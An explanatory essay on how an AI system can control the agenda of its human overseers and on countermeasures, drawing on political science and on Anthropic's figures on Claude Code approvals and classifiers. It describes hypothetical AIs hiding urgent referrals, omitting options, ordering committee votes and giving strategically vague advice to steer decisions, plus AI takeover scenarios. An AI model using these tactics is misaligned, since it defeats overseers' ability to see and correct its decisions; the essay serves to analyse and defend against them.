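# Countermeasures to AI agenda control: rival proposers, random audits and human-set agendas

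## What is agenda control, and how does an AI come to hold it?

Agenda control is power over which matters a person or group decides, which options they choose between, and how the questions put to them are worded and ordered. Political scientists developed the idea to explain how someone could get their way in a committee or a city without winning an open vote. It applies to artificial intelligence wherever an organisation lets an AI system handle many decisions under human supervision. The supervisors see only some of those decisions, usually in the form the system gives them, so they can have the final say on everything that reaches them and still have little effect on what happens.

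### Three powers in one hospital network

In a hypothetical hospital network, an AI makes 20,000 decisions a week about beds, discharge dates, referrals and operating slots. It escalates 100 of them, meaning it passes them to its overseers (the staff with authority to approve, refuse or change what it does) instead of settling them itself. The overseers have time to read 200 more, so people look at no more than 300 of the 20,000 decisions, or 1.5 percent.

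Gatekeeping is the power to keep a matter from coming up. Suppose the AI moves forty heart referrals from "urgent" to "routine" and includes none of them in its 100 escalations. The staff never get to consider whether those patients can wait, and nothing in the 100 files they receive shows that the forty were left out.

Proposal power is the power to choose which options the overseer sees. For example, when a hospital ward fills up, the AI might escalate the problem with two solutions: send eleven patients home a day early, or cancel Thursday's hip replacements. A sister hospital twenty minutes away has fourteen empty beds. If the AI doesn't mention those beds, the duty manager will weigh the two options she has, perhaps very carefully, and pick the better one without considering a transfer.

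The AI can also control wording and order. It can describe the early discharges as "releasing eleven stable patients" or "sending eleven patients home, one or two of whom will probably be back". It can put the question first on Monday's list or ninety-seventh on Friday afternoon. An alert manager can correct for slanted phrasing, since she has the matter in front of her. She may also remember the sister hospital and ring it. She can do nothing about the forty referrals, because she does not know there is anything to ask, and this makes gatekeeping the hardest of these powers to check.

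### Where the idea comes from

Around 1960, American scholars were arguing about who ran American cities. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by picking out the issues over which people openly fought and recording whose preferences won. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite governed the city. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method could register only the fights that took place. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they described the part of power that this method missed as "nondecision-making", which meant limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

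Their concern was mostly with gatekeeping. E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, had made the classic statement about options slightly earlier, writing in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He also described organisation as "the mobilization of bias", meaning that any institution favours some conflicts and suppresses others, whatever the people inside it intend.

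A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that an AI has power over the people who approve its proposals. The 1963 article makes this point about a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority already likes. Congress will pass them all, but that doesn't mean he has power over Congress. Bachrach and Baratz took this "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political theorist C. J. Friedrich. In the hospital, if a manager approves 98 of 100 proposals, the AI may be controlling her decisions, or it may have learned what she wants and be giving it to her.

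Their own definition of power was narrow and would exclude the hospital's AI. It required a conflict of values, compliance, and fear of a sanction by the person complying, and an AI that omits fourteen beds from a list threatens nobody. They would probably have called this manipulation, which they classed with force because, they argued, a manipulated person has no choice left to make. That reasoning matters more here than the label, since an overseer who cannot see an alternative can neither accept the AI's preference nor resist it.

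### Why the selecting falls to the AI

The hospital network would need about 67 times as much reading time as it has to review all 20,000 decisions, and an AI that needed so much supervision would hardly be worth running. The network therefore needs a way to select the few hundred that people will read. Staff could pick them at random or buy a second system to choose them, but it is usually cheapest to use the AI that handled the case, because it already has the file and some estimate of its own uncertainty.

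An AI can control the agenda even when people write the rule for what it escalates. If the rule is to escalate every discharge with a readmission risk above 20 percent, the AI still determines which patients exceed the threshold, because it computes the risk.

The AI's power also grows without anyone granting it more. If the workload doubles to 40,000 decisions and the staff stays the same size, the share that people can read drops from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent.

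### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to model losses of this kind mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Both work at RAND, an American research organisation, and they draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single choice.

A coalition is usually called decisive between options x and y if the group chooses x whenever everyone in the coalition prefers x, whatever the others want. It is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. In a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

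The five-person committee shows why membership should be measured separately (the example is not theirs). Replacing one human member with an AI reduces the number of all-human trios from ten to four. A second replacement reduces it to one, and a third reduces it to zero and creates the first all-AI trio. The size of a minimal coalition stays at three throughout, and each replacement may look like a small step.

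Moon and Boudreaux name three pathways by which people lose their part in decisions:

- human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people sit in deciding roles;
- AI enfranchisement, in which AIs gain decision-making power and so change the make-up of the deciding groups;
- AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the alternatives that reach the people who decide.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control the most subtle of the three. The AI casts no vote, and the options it excludes "are just not there anymore".

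Humans can lose power to an AI that controls the agenda even though every human keeps their vote. If an AI outside the committee drafts the options, all ten human trios are still decisive between any two options it presents. But they have no say over an option it leaves out, so the AI is a decisive coalition of one for keeping an option off the agenda.

The model's trajectory ends in a single minimal coalition that can decide every choice. One human autocrat would also meet this condition, so it does not require AI. Boudreaux, speaking to RAND, described a version with AIs in control. He thought it would be hard to undo because the AIs would have to agree to hand power back, people would have lost the skills to take it, and removing the systems from every institution would be costly.

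These arguments are reasonable, but they are not based on measurements. The mathematics shows what follows if coalitions shift, but not whether they are shifting, how fast, or whether there is a point past which nobody can shift them back. Moon and Boudreaux take the idea of such a point from earlier theories. The "agency audits" that would apply the approach to new AI models were still under development in June 2026.

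Agenda control also makes the metrics harder to apply, because to count who is decisive over which options, an auditor needs a list of all the options, including those the AI left out. In the hospital example, someone has to know about the fourteen beds. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields, but a committee made up entirely of doctors and managers would meet any such minimum even if the AI wrote the list they chose from. They also call for benchmarks that measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach people, which would address the problem more directly.

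### Who decides when a coding agent asks

The best figures on how people and an AI share decisions in daily use come from software development. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs for a user. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

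Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), against 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible for programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. But Anthropic concedes that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Most of the hospital AI's decisions are of that sort, and people can interrupt only what they can see happening.

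The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11 percent. So when this agent consults a human, it most often exercises proposal power, because the user picks from a menu that the agent drew up. Anthropic says that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and acknowledges in a footnote that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, and the count does not include questions that the agent should have asked but did not.

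Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans. The 97 percent alone proves little, since most prompts probably concerned harmless commands. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions that each included one prompt showing a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. These figures may overstate users' carelessness, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Even so, the right to refuse is a weak form of control if people use it against only about one dangerous command in seven.

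Many users had already given up the right to approve actions. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In August the company changed the default for its individual and team plans, so that an automated classifier now screens each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. When an action is blocked, Claude tries another route or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

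In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The software blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11 percent would still have gone through. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product change, and they suggest that the change makes each action safer. The change also moves agenda control, because the person used to see every action, and approved nearly all of them, but now sees what the classifier and the agent pass on, at thresholds that Anthropic chose.

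### Agenda control without ill intent

An AI can control an agenda without intending to. Under the earlier rule, discharges go to the staff when the readmission risk exceeds 20 percent. Patients who live at the edge of the network's area might tend to go to another hospital when they fall ill again. Those readmissions would never enter the network's records, so the AI would underestimate the risk for these patients and not send their cases to the staff. The staff would read their hundred files, find that each one deserved attention, and conclude that the system works. They would see the same hundred files if the AI had set out to hide those patients.

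The miss rate is the share of unescalated decisions that should have gone to the staff. Even at a miss rate of 1 percent, the 19,900 decisions that the AI keeps include 199 that the staff should have seen, about twice as many as the AI escalates.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, criticised them for not separating issues that somebody covertly suppresses from issues that fall victim to a general mobilisation of bias. The distinction is necessary for assigning blame, although the patients at the edge of the network are missing from the list either way. Intent also matters once the staff start checking, because a badly set threshold stays the same until somebody changes it, whereas an AI with aims of its own might change what it hides.

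Each remedy works on a different part of the problem. A better fall-back (what happens if the overseer refuses) limits how far a sole proposer can push someone who may only say yes or no. A right to amend lets the duty manager add the fourteen beds herself, if she knows about them. If she does not, a rival proposer that is independent of the first AI has a reason to mention them. In debate, AIs argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that each will expose what the other left out. Random audits sample the 19,900 decisions that the AI kept, so they can turn up the forty heart referrals that nobody thought to ask about. Overseers can also write some of the questions before the AI's suggestions can influence their judgement, much as Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything.

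## How much can a sole proposer gain from an overseer who can only approve or refuse?

Suppose a hospital duty manager can accept or refuse an AI's plan for the night but can't change it. Political scientists call this a closed rule. How much worse off it leaves her depends largely on what happens if she refuses. If the ward would then have no plan for the night, she will accept a plan she dislikes, and an AI that can predict this can propose one.

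*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much such a proposer can get. In the paper's model, an official, typically a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and proposes an amount to voters. If they reject it, the budget reverts to an amount set by law, such as zero or last year's spending. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that a superintendent with no competitor doesn't have to offer the level of spending the median voter wants (half the voters want more, half want less). Economists had usually assumed that competition between politicians would bring spending to that level.

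### The model on a line

The same reasoning fits one AI and one overseer. Suppose an AI proposes a discharge time for a group of patients to a manager. An outcome of zero is the time she would choose if fully informed, positive numbers are hours earlier and negative numbers are hours later. An hour too early bothers her as much as an hour too late. The AI's goal is to empty beds, and it would send everyone home ten hours early, so its bias (the distance between its preferred outcome and her fully informed choice) is 10. It knows her preferences and the fall-back.

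The manager accepts any proposal that leaves her no further from zero than the fall-back would. If the fall-back is −4, perhaps because the next doctor's round is in the evening, she accepts anything from −4 to 4. The AI picks the acceptable proposal it likes best, which is 4. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If she said no, the AI would propose 3.99.)

The overseer ends up 4 hours from her choice, as far as a refusal would have left her. The AI ends up 6 hours from its goal instead of 14, so it gets the whole gain from the agreement. A proposal of 0 would have left both better off than a refusal, but only the AI could make proposals, and it had no reason to make that one.

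With a fall-back of −1, she refuses everything beyond 1, so the AI gets only 1.

The AI does best by proposing nothing when the fall-back is 3, as it would be if a standing rule already sent these patients home three hours early. The manager would gladly move to 0, but she would accept no time that the AI prefers to 3. The AI therefore never raises the matter, and the discharge time stays at 3. This is called gatekeeping, and her right to refuse can't prevent it because she receives no proposal to refuse. A second proposer who wanted later discharges would have a reason to raise the matter.

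| Fall-back | Manager accepts | AI proposes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 10 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 to 3 | nothing | 3 |
| 12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, the outcome is as far from zero as the fall-back or the AI's bias, whichever is smaller. Once the bias exceeds the fall-back's distance from zero, increasing it further doesn't change the outcome. With a fall-back of −4, AIs with biases of 10 and 1,000 both get 4. The manager can therefore limit what the AI gets from her without knowing how biased it is.

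### Improving the fall-back

The first remedy is to make refusal less harmful to the manager. Moving the fall-back from −4 to −1 moves the outcome from 4 to 1, even though the AI's bias and the manager's powers stay the same.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the state of the old one. Yet the worse the old bridge is, the more spending the department can get voters to approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will pass a plan so large that every one of them would have preferred a smaller one.

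Going beyond their formal model, they argued that making every government programme justify its budget from zero, as some reformers wanted, could backfire. If a legislature cannot do without a programme, a fall-back of zero strengthens the agency that runs it. A hospital that relied on switching its AI off would have much the same problem, because the threat is only as credible as the hospital's ability to run without the AI.

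A better fall-back might be a safe default, such as leaving patients in their current beds overnight, or a manual procedure in which staff draw up the bed plan from a ward list. The hospital would have to test the manual procedure and keep people in practice, which takes staff time even in weeks when nobody refuses a plan.

The manager can use this remedy without understanding the proposal. If she cannot tell whether a plan will put her one hour or six hours from her choice, she can refuse it and take a fall-back that she knows is one hour away. She will refuse some good plans this way. The protection depends on her refusing when in doubt, so people who approve by habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, get little from it.

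Romer and Rosenthal's model assumes that the proposer cannot influence the fall-back, which may not be true in a hospital. The hospital's AI makes thousands of other decisions, and some of them determine what happens after a refusal. If it has filled the spare beds by Wednesday, the manual plan used if Thursday's proposal is refused will be poor.

Another assumption of the model is that the fall-back applies when the proposer makes no proposal. But when the AI moves forty heart referrals to "routine" without escalating them, its own decision takes effect. A better fall-back helps in that case only if the safe outcome is automatic, for example under a rule that an urgent referral stays urgent until a person agrees to change it.

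### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts offer a real-world test because the state changed their fall-back. Under the old rule, a district could raise a set amount without asking its voters. That amount was based on the district's 1916 spending plus 6 percent a year, so it varied widely for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and in many districts it was zero. Raising more required voter approval, and a district that kept losing these votes might have to close its schools. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* reported in 1987 that such closures had happened nine times since 1976.

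Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 school districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fall-back budget of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with fall-backs just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. This fits the model, since voters in the districts below it faced closed schools if they refused. Given the estimate's standard error, the difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent.

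The simple model fits worse above the line. It predicts that a higher fall-back leads to lower proposals, but a fall-back 10 percent higher went with proposals about 1.8 percent higher. Ladha and colleagues note that the theory allows either direction once turnout is uncertain, but that also makes the theory harder to refute. Their estimates are better evidence that a disastrous fall-back strengthens the proposer than that every small improvement in the fall-back weakens the proposer.

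Voters also had to know what the fall-back was. The state paid districts an average of $229 per student even if the budget failed, but voters behaved as if this money did not exist. If they had counted it, nearly every district would have been above the line. A hospital would therefore need to tell its managers what happens if they refuse a proposal, and letting the AI write that description would be unwise.

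The superintendents often misjudged their voters, who rejected 42 of the 111 first proposals. An AI with a year's record of one manager's approvals might misjudge her less often, so its proposals could come closer to the most she will accept.

In May 1987, 55.5 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that changed the rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. Under this "safety net", a district could, without a new vote, levy as much for operating costs as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter?*, treating 1987 through 1990 as the safety-net period. They found that the safety net sharply limited the superintendents' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. A change in the rule is more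 convincing evidence than a comparison between districts, because districts with low spending in 1916 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The safety net also had drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 37 of the state's 304 districts were running on it in its first autumn. Hillsboro cut 50 teachers after voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and La Grande stopped paying for band, drama and all sports. Critics called it a "safety noose". Because last year's dollars buy less as costs rise, a fall-back of this kind gets worse every year unless somebody updates it. The same would happen to a manual bed plan that nobody revised when a new ward opened.

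The proposers and overseers in Oregon were all people, so the case for a better fall-back when the proposer is an AI still depends on the model and on how closely an AI resembles a superintendent.

### When the overseer is a committee

A fall-back protects a single manager because she can compare each proposal with it and refuse. A committee may lack this protection, since a majority's preferences can run in a circle even when each member's are perfectly consistent. Suppose three people must decide what to do about a full ward, and rank the options like this:

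| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief physician | early discharges | cancelled operations | transfers |
| Head nurse | cancelled operations | transfers | early discharges |
| Finance director | transfers | early discharges | cancelled operations |

Two of the three members prefer early discharges to cancelled operations, two prefer cancelled operations to transfers, and two prefer transfers to early discharges. If the AI puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. To get early discharges, the AI starts with a vote between cancelled operations and transfers. Cancelled operations win, then lose to early discharges. The order of the votes decides the result, even though the AI conceals no option and the members vote honestly.

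Looking ahead does not help the members here. If they foresee that cancelled operations would lose the second vote, they will treat the first vote as a choice between early discharges and transfers, and transfers will win. But an AI that expects this can leave cancelled operations until the second vote and still get the early discharges it wants.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, considered options that differ in at least two respects, such as cost and waiting time, and voters who each prefer whatever lies closer to their own ideal point. He showed that a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other, unless there is an option that no other can beat. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that such chains link almost any pair of options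 under a much wider class of preferences. A chain can end at an option that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

The theorem applies only if voters consider each vote without thinking about the next. It also shows only that a path exists, and that path may be long. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, showed that leading a committee towards the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than leading it away. If the options differ in only one respect and each member prefers those nearer their ideal point, the median member's choice beats all the others and no cycle arises.

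Later theorists were somewhat reassured that voters who look ahead constrain a proposer that must fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer that instead chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote and cannot commit to later ones. The voters foresee how the game will go. In each round, a majority decides whether the new proposal replaces the current default, and the default that remains after the last round takes effect.

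The result depends on a condition called manipulability, which means that for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer to it. If this holds and there are enough rounds, the proposer gets its favourite from any starting point. With a finite list of options and no ties, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough. If manipulability fails, there are some starting points from which the proposer cannot get its favourite.

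The example has four options, w, x, y and z, which the proposer prefers in that order. The first voter ranks them z, w, x, y; the second ranks them x, y, z, w; and the third ranks them y, z, w, x. Voting starts from z and lasts three rounds.

It is easiest to reason backwards. In the last round, the proposer offers the best option that can beat the default: y if the default is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. With two rounds left, a default of z therefore leads to x, and a default of y leads to w. So when the proposer offers y in the first round, the voters are choosing between ending at w if y passes and at x if it fails. Two of them prefer w, so y passes, followed by x and then w in the next two rounds.

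All three voters prefer z, where they started, to w, where they finish. They foresee this outcome, but rejecting y would eventually lead to x, which the first and third voters like even less than w. Any one of them deciding alone could have kept z or moved to something better, but the committee cannot keep z.

Manipulability is common in the standard models. Ali and colleagues show that it almost always holds when options differ in three or more independent respects, and that side payments can create it in any majority vote. A proposer can therefore gain by bundling a simple question with others, even with questions already settled in its favour. Ali and colleagues also assume, in their 2023 slides *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. The proposer also needs there to be a final round, because it has much less power in related models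 without a deadline.

These theorems assume idealised voters, and real committee members seldom know each other's rankings so well. They still suggest some easy precautions a committee could take, such as refusing bundles and allowing the AI only one proposal on each matter. In the four-option example, a single round would end at y, which a majority at least prefers to z.

### Why a single overseer does not go round in circles

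A single manager avoids the cycle if her preferences are consistent, meaning that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. Each proposal she accepts on its merits is at least as good to her as what it replaces, so no series of acceptances can leave her with something she likes less than what she started with. If the AI had ten tries at the discharge question, with a fall-back of −4, it would get 4 on the first try and could not improve on that with the other nine.

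She loses this protection if her preferences shift with the wording, so that she approves "releasing stable patients" on Monday and refuses the same discharges under another name on Tuesday. A hospital can also lose it by dividing one matter among several people. Suppose the three committee members take turns as duty manager, and each can approve a change alone. With early discharges in force, the head nurse approves a switch to transfers. On the next shift, the chief physician approves a switch to cancelled operations, and the finance director then approves a return to early discharges. The AI can stop making proposals once the policy it prefers is in force. The hospital could prevent this by leaving each matter with one person throughout, or by having the three agree on a ranking before the AI proposes anything.

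## Does a right to amend the AI's proposals restore control?

If the duty manager may change the AI's plan as well as accept or refuse it, she has what political scientists call an open rule. When she knows everything the AI knows, this gives her full control over any matter that reaches her. In the earlier example with a fall-back of −4, the AI proposed sending patients home 4 hours early. Under an open rule, she changes the 4 to 0, the time she prefers. She would do the same to a proposal of 10 or −3, so the AI gains nothing by proposing strategically. The fall-back no longer matters either, because she has no need to refuse.

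The right to amend does not help her when the fall-back is 3. The AI kept silent in that case under the closed rule, and it will do the same under an open rule, because she would amend any proposal to 0. To change the outcome, she needs to know that the matter exists and have the right to raise it herself.

The hospital uses the AI because it has knowledge that the manager lacks. So even if she can amend the plan however she likes, she may still depend on the AI's advice about which changes to make.

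### Advice from one biased adviser

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can tell a decision-maker whose aims differ from its own. Economists call this cheap talk because the adviser can make any claim without penalty and the decision-maker cannot check it.

Suppose a group of patients will become fit to go home at some moment in the next 24 hours, with every moment equally likely. Only the AI knows when. The manager wants to discharge them then, and the AI wants to discharge them 72 minutes earlier. Measured in days, the range of possible times is 1 and the AI's bias is 0.05. The loss is the square of the error, so a two-hour error counts four times as much as a one-hour error.

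If the manager believed whatever time the AI named, it would name one 72 minutes too soon. She can foresee this and add 72 minutes, but the AI can foresee her correction and name a still earlier time. No exact statement survives this reasoning, though a rough one can. With these numbers, the AI can credibly send three messages:

| Message | When the patients will be fit | Discharge time she chooses |
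|---|---|---|
| "Early" | 0 to 12.8 hours from now | 6.4 hours |
| "Middle" | 12.8 to 20.8 hours | 16.8 hours |
| "Late" | 20.8 to 24 hours | 22.4 hours |

The AI has no reason to lie about which message applies. Patients who will be fit after 12.8 hours are on the border between "early" and "middle", and the AI would like them discharged at 11.6 hours. Saying "early" gets them discharged at 6.4 hours and saying "middle" at 16.8, each 5.2 hours from the AI's preferred time. "Middle" suits the AI better for patients who will be fit later than 12.8 hours, and "early" for those who will be fit sooner. "Early" covers the longest stretch because the AI is most tempted to overuse it.

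The manager's expected loss is now 0.016. Without advice, she would choose 12 hours for everyone and expect a loss of 0.083. If she let the AI decide, every patient would leave 72 minutes too soon, but the loss would be only 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. She does worse by keeping the decision because the AI gives her less precise information when it expects her to act on it.

The 0.016 figure is also the best she can get from advice. The same game has other stable outcomes with fewer messages, including one in which she ignores the AI and it has no reason to say anything useful.

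The result depends on the AI anticipating her correction. If a badly calibrated system always reported times 72 minutes too early, whatever she did, she could add 72 minutes and be exactly right. That would stop working if the hospital retrained the system on her decisions and it learned to allow for her correction. She would also do better if she could check some of the AI's claims, or if she had a second adviser with a different bias.

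### Why a legislature might tie its own hands

The United States House of Representatives sets its own rules by majority vote, yet the majority has often voted to bar itself from amending committ bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argued that this can be in the majority's interest. In their model, a committee can put effort into learning what a policy will lead to, then proposes a bill to the full chamber. Under an open rule, the chamber may pass anything it likes, so the bill is only advice, and the committee keeps it vague, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. Under a closed rule, the chamber must choose between the bill and the status quo.

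Suppose the hospital adopts a closed rule, with a fall-back of discharging everyone at 12 hours, the time the manager would choose without advice. In four cases out of five, the AI proposes its preferred time, which is 72 minutes before the patients will be fit. The manager can then work out exactly when they will be fit, and she approves the proposal because it is better than the fall-back. In the remaining cases, the patients will be fit between 8.4 and 13.2 hours from now. The fall-back is then too close to the right time for the AI to get its preferred time approved, and she learns the right time only roughly.

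| Arrangement | Expected loss | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides without advice | 0.083 | 6.9 hours |
| Manager hears the AI, then decides (open rule) | 0.016 | 3.0 hours |
| AI proposes, manager may only refuse (closed rule) | 0.0032 | 1.4 hours |
| AI decides | 0.0025 | 1.2 hours |

The typical miss is the square root of the expected loss, converted to hours.

The closed rule works only if the manager keeps her promise not to amend. Once the AI's proposal has revealed the true time, she would like to add 72 minutes, and if the AI expects her to, it will go back to vague messages. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the House makes its promises more credible by handing procedural powers to others, such as the Speaker and the Committee on Rules. A hospital could do something similar by locking the discharge time on the manager's screen.

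The closed rule also gives the committee more reason to study the matter. With a bias of 0.05, their formulas imply that the committee would accept a cost of up to 0.067 to become informed under an open rule, and up to 0.085 under a closed one. This part of the argument may not apply to AI. Committee members have other things to do and may stop studying bills that the chamber rewrites anyway. An AI that the hospital has set up to examine every file will probably do so whether or not the manager edits its plans.

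The closed rule's advantage disappears as the bias grows. If the committee would study the matter under either rule, the closed rule is better for the chamber, according to the formulas, only up to a bias of about 16 percent of the range, or 3.8 hours out of 24. Above that, the chamber does better to keep its right to amend, unless the committee would study the matter only under the closed rule. When the bias is very large, keeping the right to amend is better in every case.

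Gilligan and Krehbiel cite the history of the House as evidence. Restrictive rules spread from the 1870s, when industry and national markets were growing fast and the effects of new laws were hard to foresee. That fits their theory, but it also fits the explanation that the leadership restricted amendments to get its own way. They recount that Speaker Joseph Cannon told the House in 1904 that, other things being nearly equal, he had a perfect right to call on a member from his own side.

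### When is it better to let the AI decide?

The less the manager knows, the more she loses by keeping the decision. If the AI's bias is one hour and the patients could be fit to leave at any time in the next 20 hours, her expected loss from deciding after hearing the AI is about 6.4 squared hours. If the range is 100 hours instead, her expected loss is about 33. If she lets the AI decide, her loss is 1 in both cases, because every patient leaves one hour too soon.

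The advice still helps, because her loss without it would be 33 with the shorter range and 833 with the longer one. But when the bias is small, her loss from deciding after advice is roughly a third of the product of the bias and the range, while her loss from handing over the decision depends only on the bias. In this example, handing over is better whenever the AI's advice is informative. The advice becomes worthless once the bias reaches 25 percent of the range, and she does better by deciding herself only when the bias exceeds 29 percent.

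*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal (the person with authority) does better to delegate to a better-informed agent than to ask for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. In the table above, for example, the manager loses slightly more with a veto (0.0032) than without one (0.0025).

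This result seems to imply that an overseer should leave alone an AI that knows far more than she does, which is awkward for anyone who wants people to keep control of AI. But it assumes that she knows how biased the AI is, and with AI systems that is often in doubt. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that either arrangement can be better when the conflict of interest depends on something only the agent knows.

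Now suppose that, with a range of 20 hours, the AI probably has a bias of one hour, but there is a one-in-four chance that it would send every patient home immediately, whatever their condition. Her average loss from handing over the decision is then 34, slightly more than the 33 she would lose by ignoring the AI and discharging everyone at 10 hours.

Expected loss is also a poor guide when some outcomes are ruinous. Under this measure, many well-timed discharges can offset one that kills a patient, which a hospital would not accept.

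The manager can reduce both problems by delegating within limits. She might let the AI choose any discharge time after the last blood test has come back. She can set such a limit without knowing the AI's bias, but she has to know in advance which outcomes to rule out.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested limited delegation in a laboratory. A manager and a worker had three projects to choose from, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, project A paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, project B paid each of them 80, and project C paid the manager 10 and the worker 120. The manager could hear the worker's advice and then decide, or let the worker choose from a list the manager had drawn up.

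In theory, a manager who delegates should offer all three projects if the chance of conflict is below 30 percent, all but C if it is between 30 and about 48 percent, and only A if it is higher. Leaving out C can mean a large loss, because in one of the situations without conflict, C gives the manager 100 and the next best project gives 10.

The participants did shorten the list as conflict became more likely, but their choice between delegating and asking for advice was not clearly related to the chance of conflict. Advice also worked better than the simplest predictions implied, because workers nearly always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few trusting managers may be enough to make honesty worthwhile, even for workers who are mostly self-interested. This is encouraging for advice between people,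 but an AI adviser might be more honest than these workers or much less honest.

### What people do with a right to amend

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) directly tested the right to amend, in a setting where nobody had private information. Groups of five students divided $25 by majority vote. The experimenters picked one member's proposal at random. Under the closed rule, the group voted on it immediately. Under the open rule, another member, also picked at random, could either send it to a vote or propose an amendment to run against it. Whenever a round ended without agreement, the money shrank by a fifth.

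In the proposals that passed, the proposer kept an average of $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. An equal share would have been $5, so the right to amend removed almost two-thirds of the proposer's advantage. Amendment rights also protected the members whose votes the proposer did not need. In the last five of the fifteen divisions, 65 percent of closed-rule proposals left two members with $2 or less between them, compared with 4 percent of open-rule proposals.

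Much of this happened without any amendments. Participants who were offered less than $4 in the first round always chose to amend, and proposers learned to avoid provoking amendments. The open rule did cause delay, since about a quarter of first proposals did not pass at once, compared with about 4 percent under the closed rule.

The participants could easily correct an unfair proposal because they knew the total and saw everyone's share. If a proposer had hidden another $15, the others would presumably have amended the proposal to divide the $25 more fairly and left the $15 untouched. An AI that omits fourteen empty beds from a plan is like that proposer.

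A right to amend has a further weakness, because somebody has to decide who may offer amendments. Gilligan and Krehbiel describe special orders in Congress, which set the terms for debating a single bill. Some allowed only amendments listed in the order itself, and another allowed only those recommended by the committee responsible for the bill. Members also needed the Speaker's permission to speak, and in 1900 Speaker David Henderson said he would call on nobody unless he knew what they meant to bring up. A member could be free to amend the bills before the House and still have no way to raise a matter the Speaker wanted to avoid.

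In the Senate, the majority leader can offer amendments until there is no room for anyone else's, a tactic known as filling the amendment tree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* (2026) argues that minority senators became less willing to help bring bills to the floor as they lost chances to amend them. The foundation is a think tank that advocates reform, and partisan obstruction has other obvious causes. The tactic itself shows that a right to amend can remain in the rules but be of little use.

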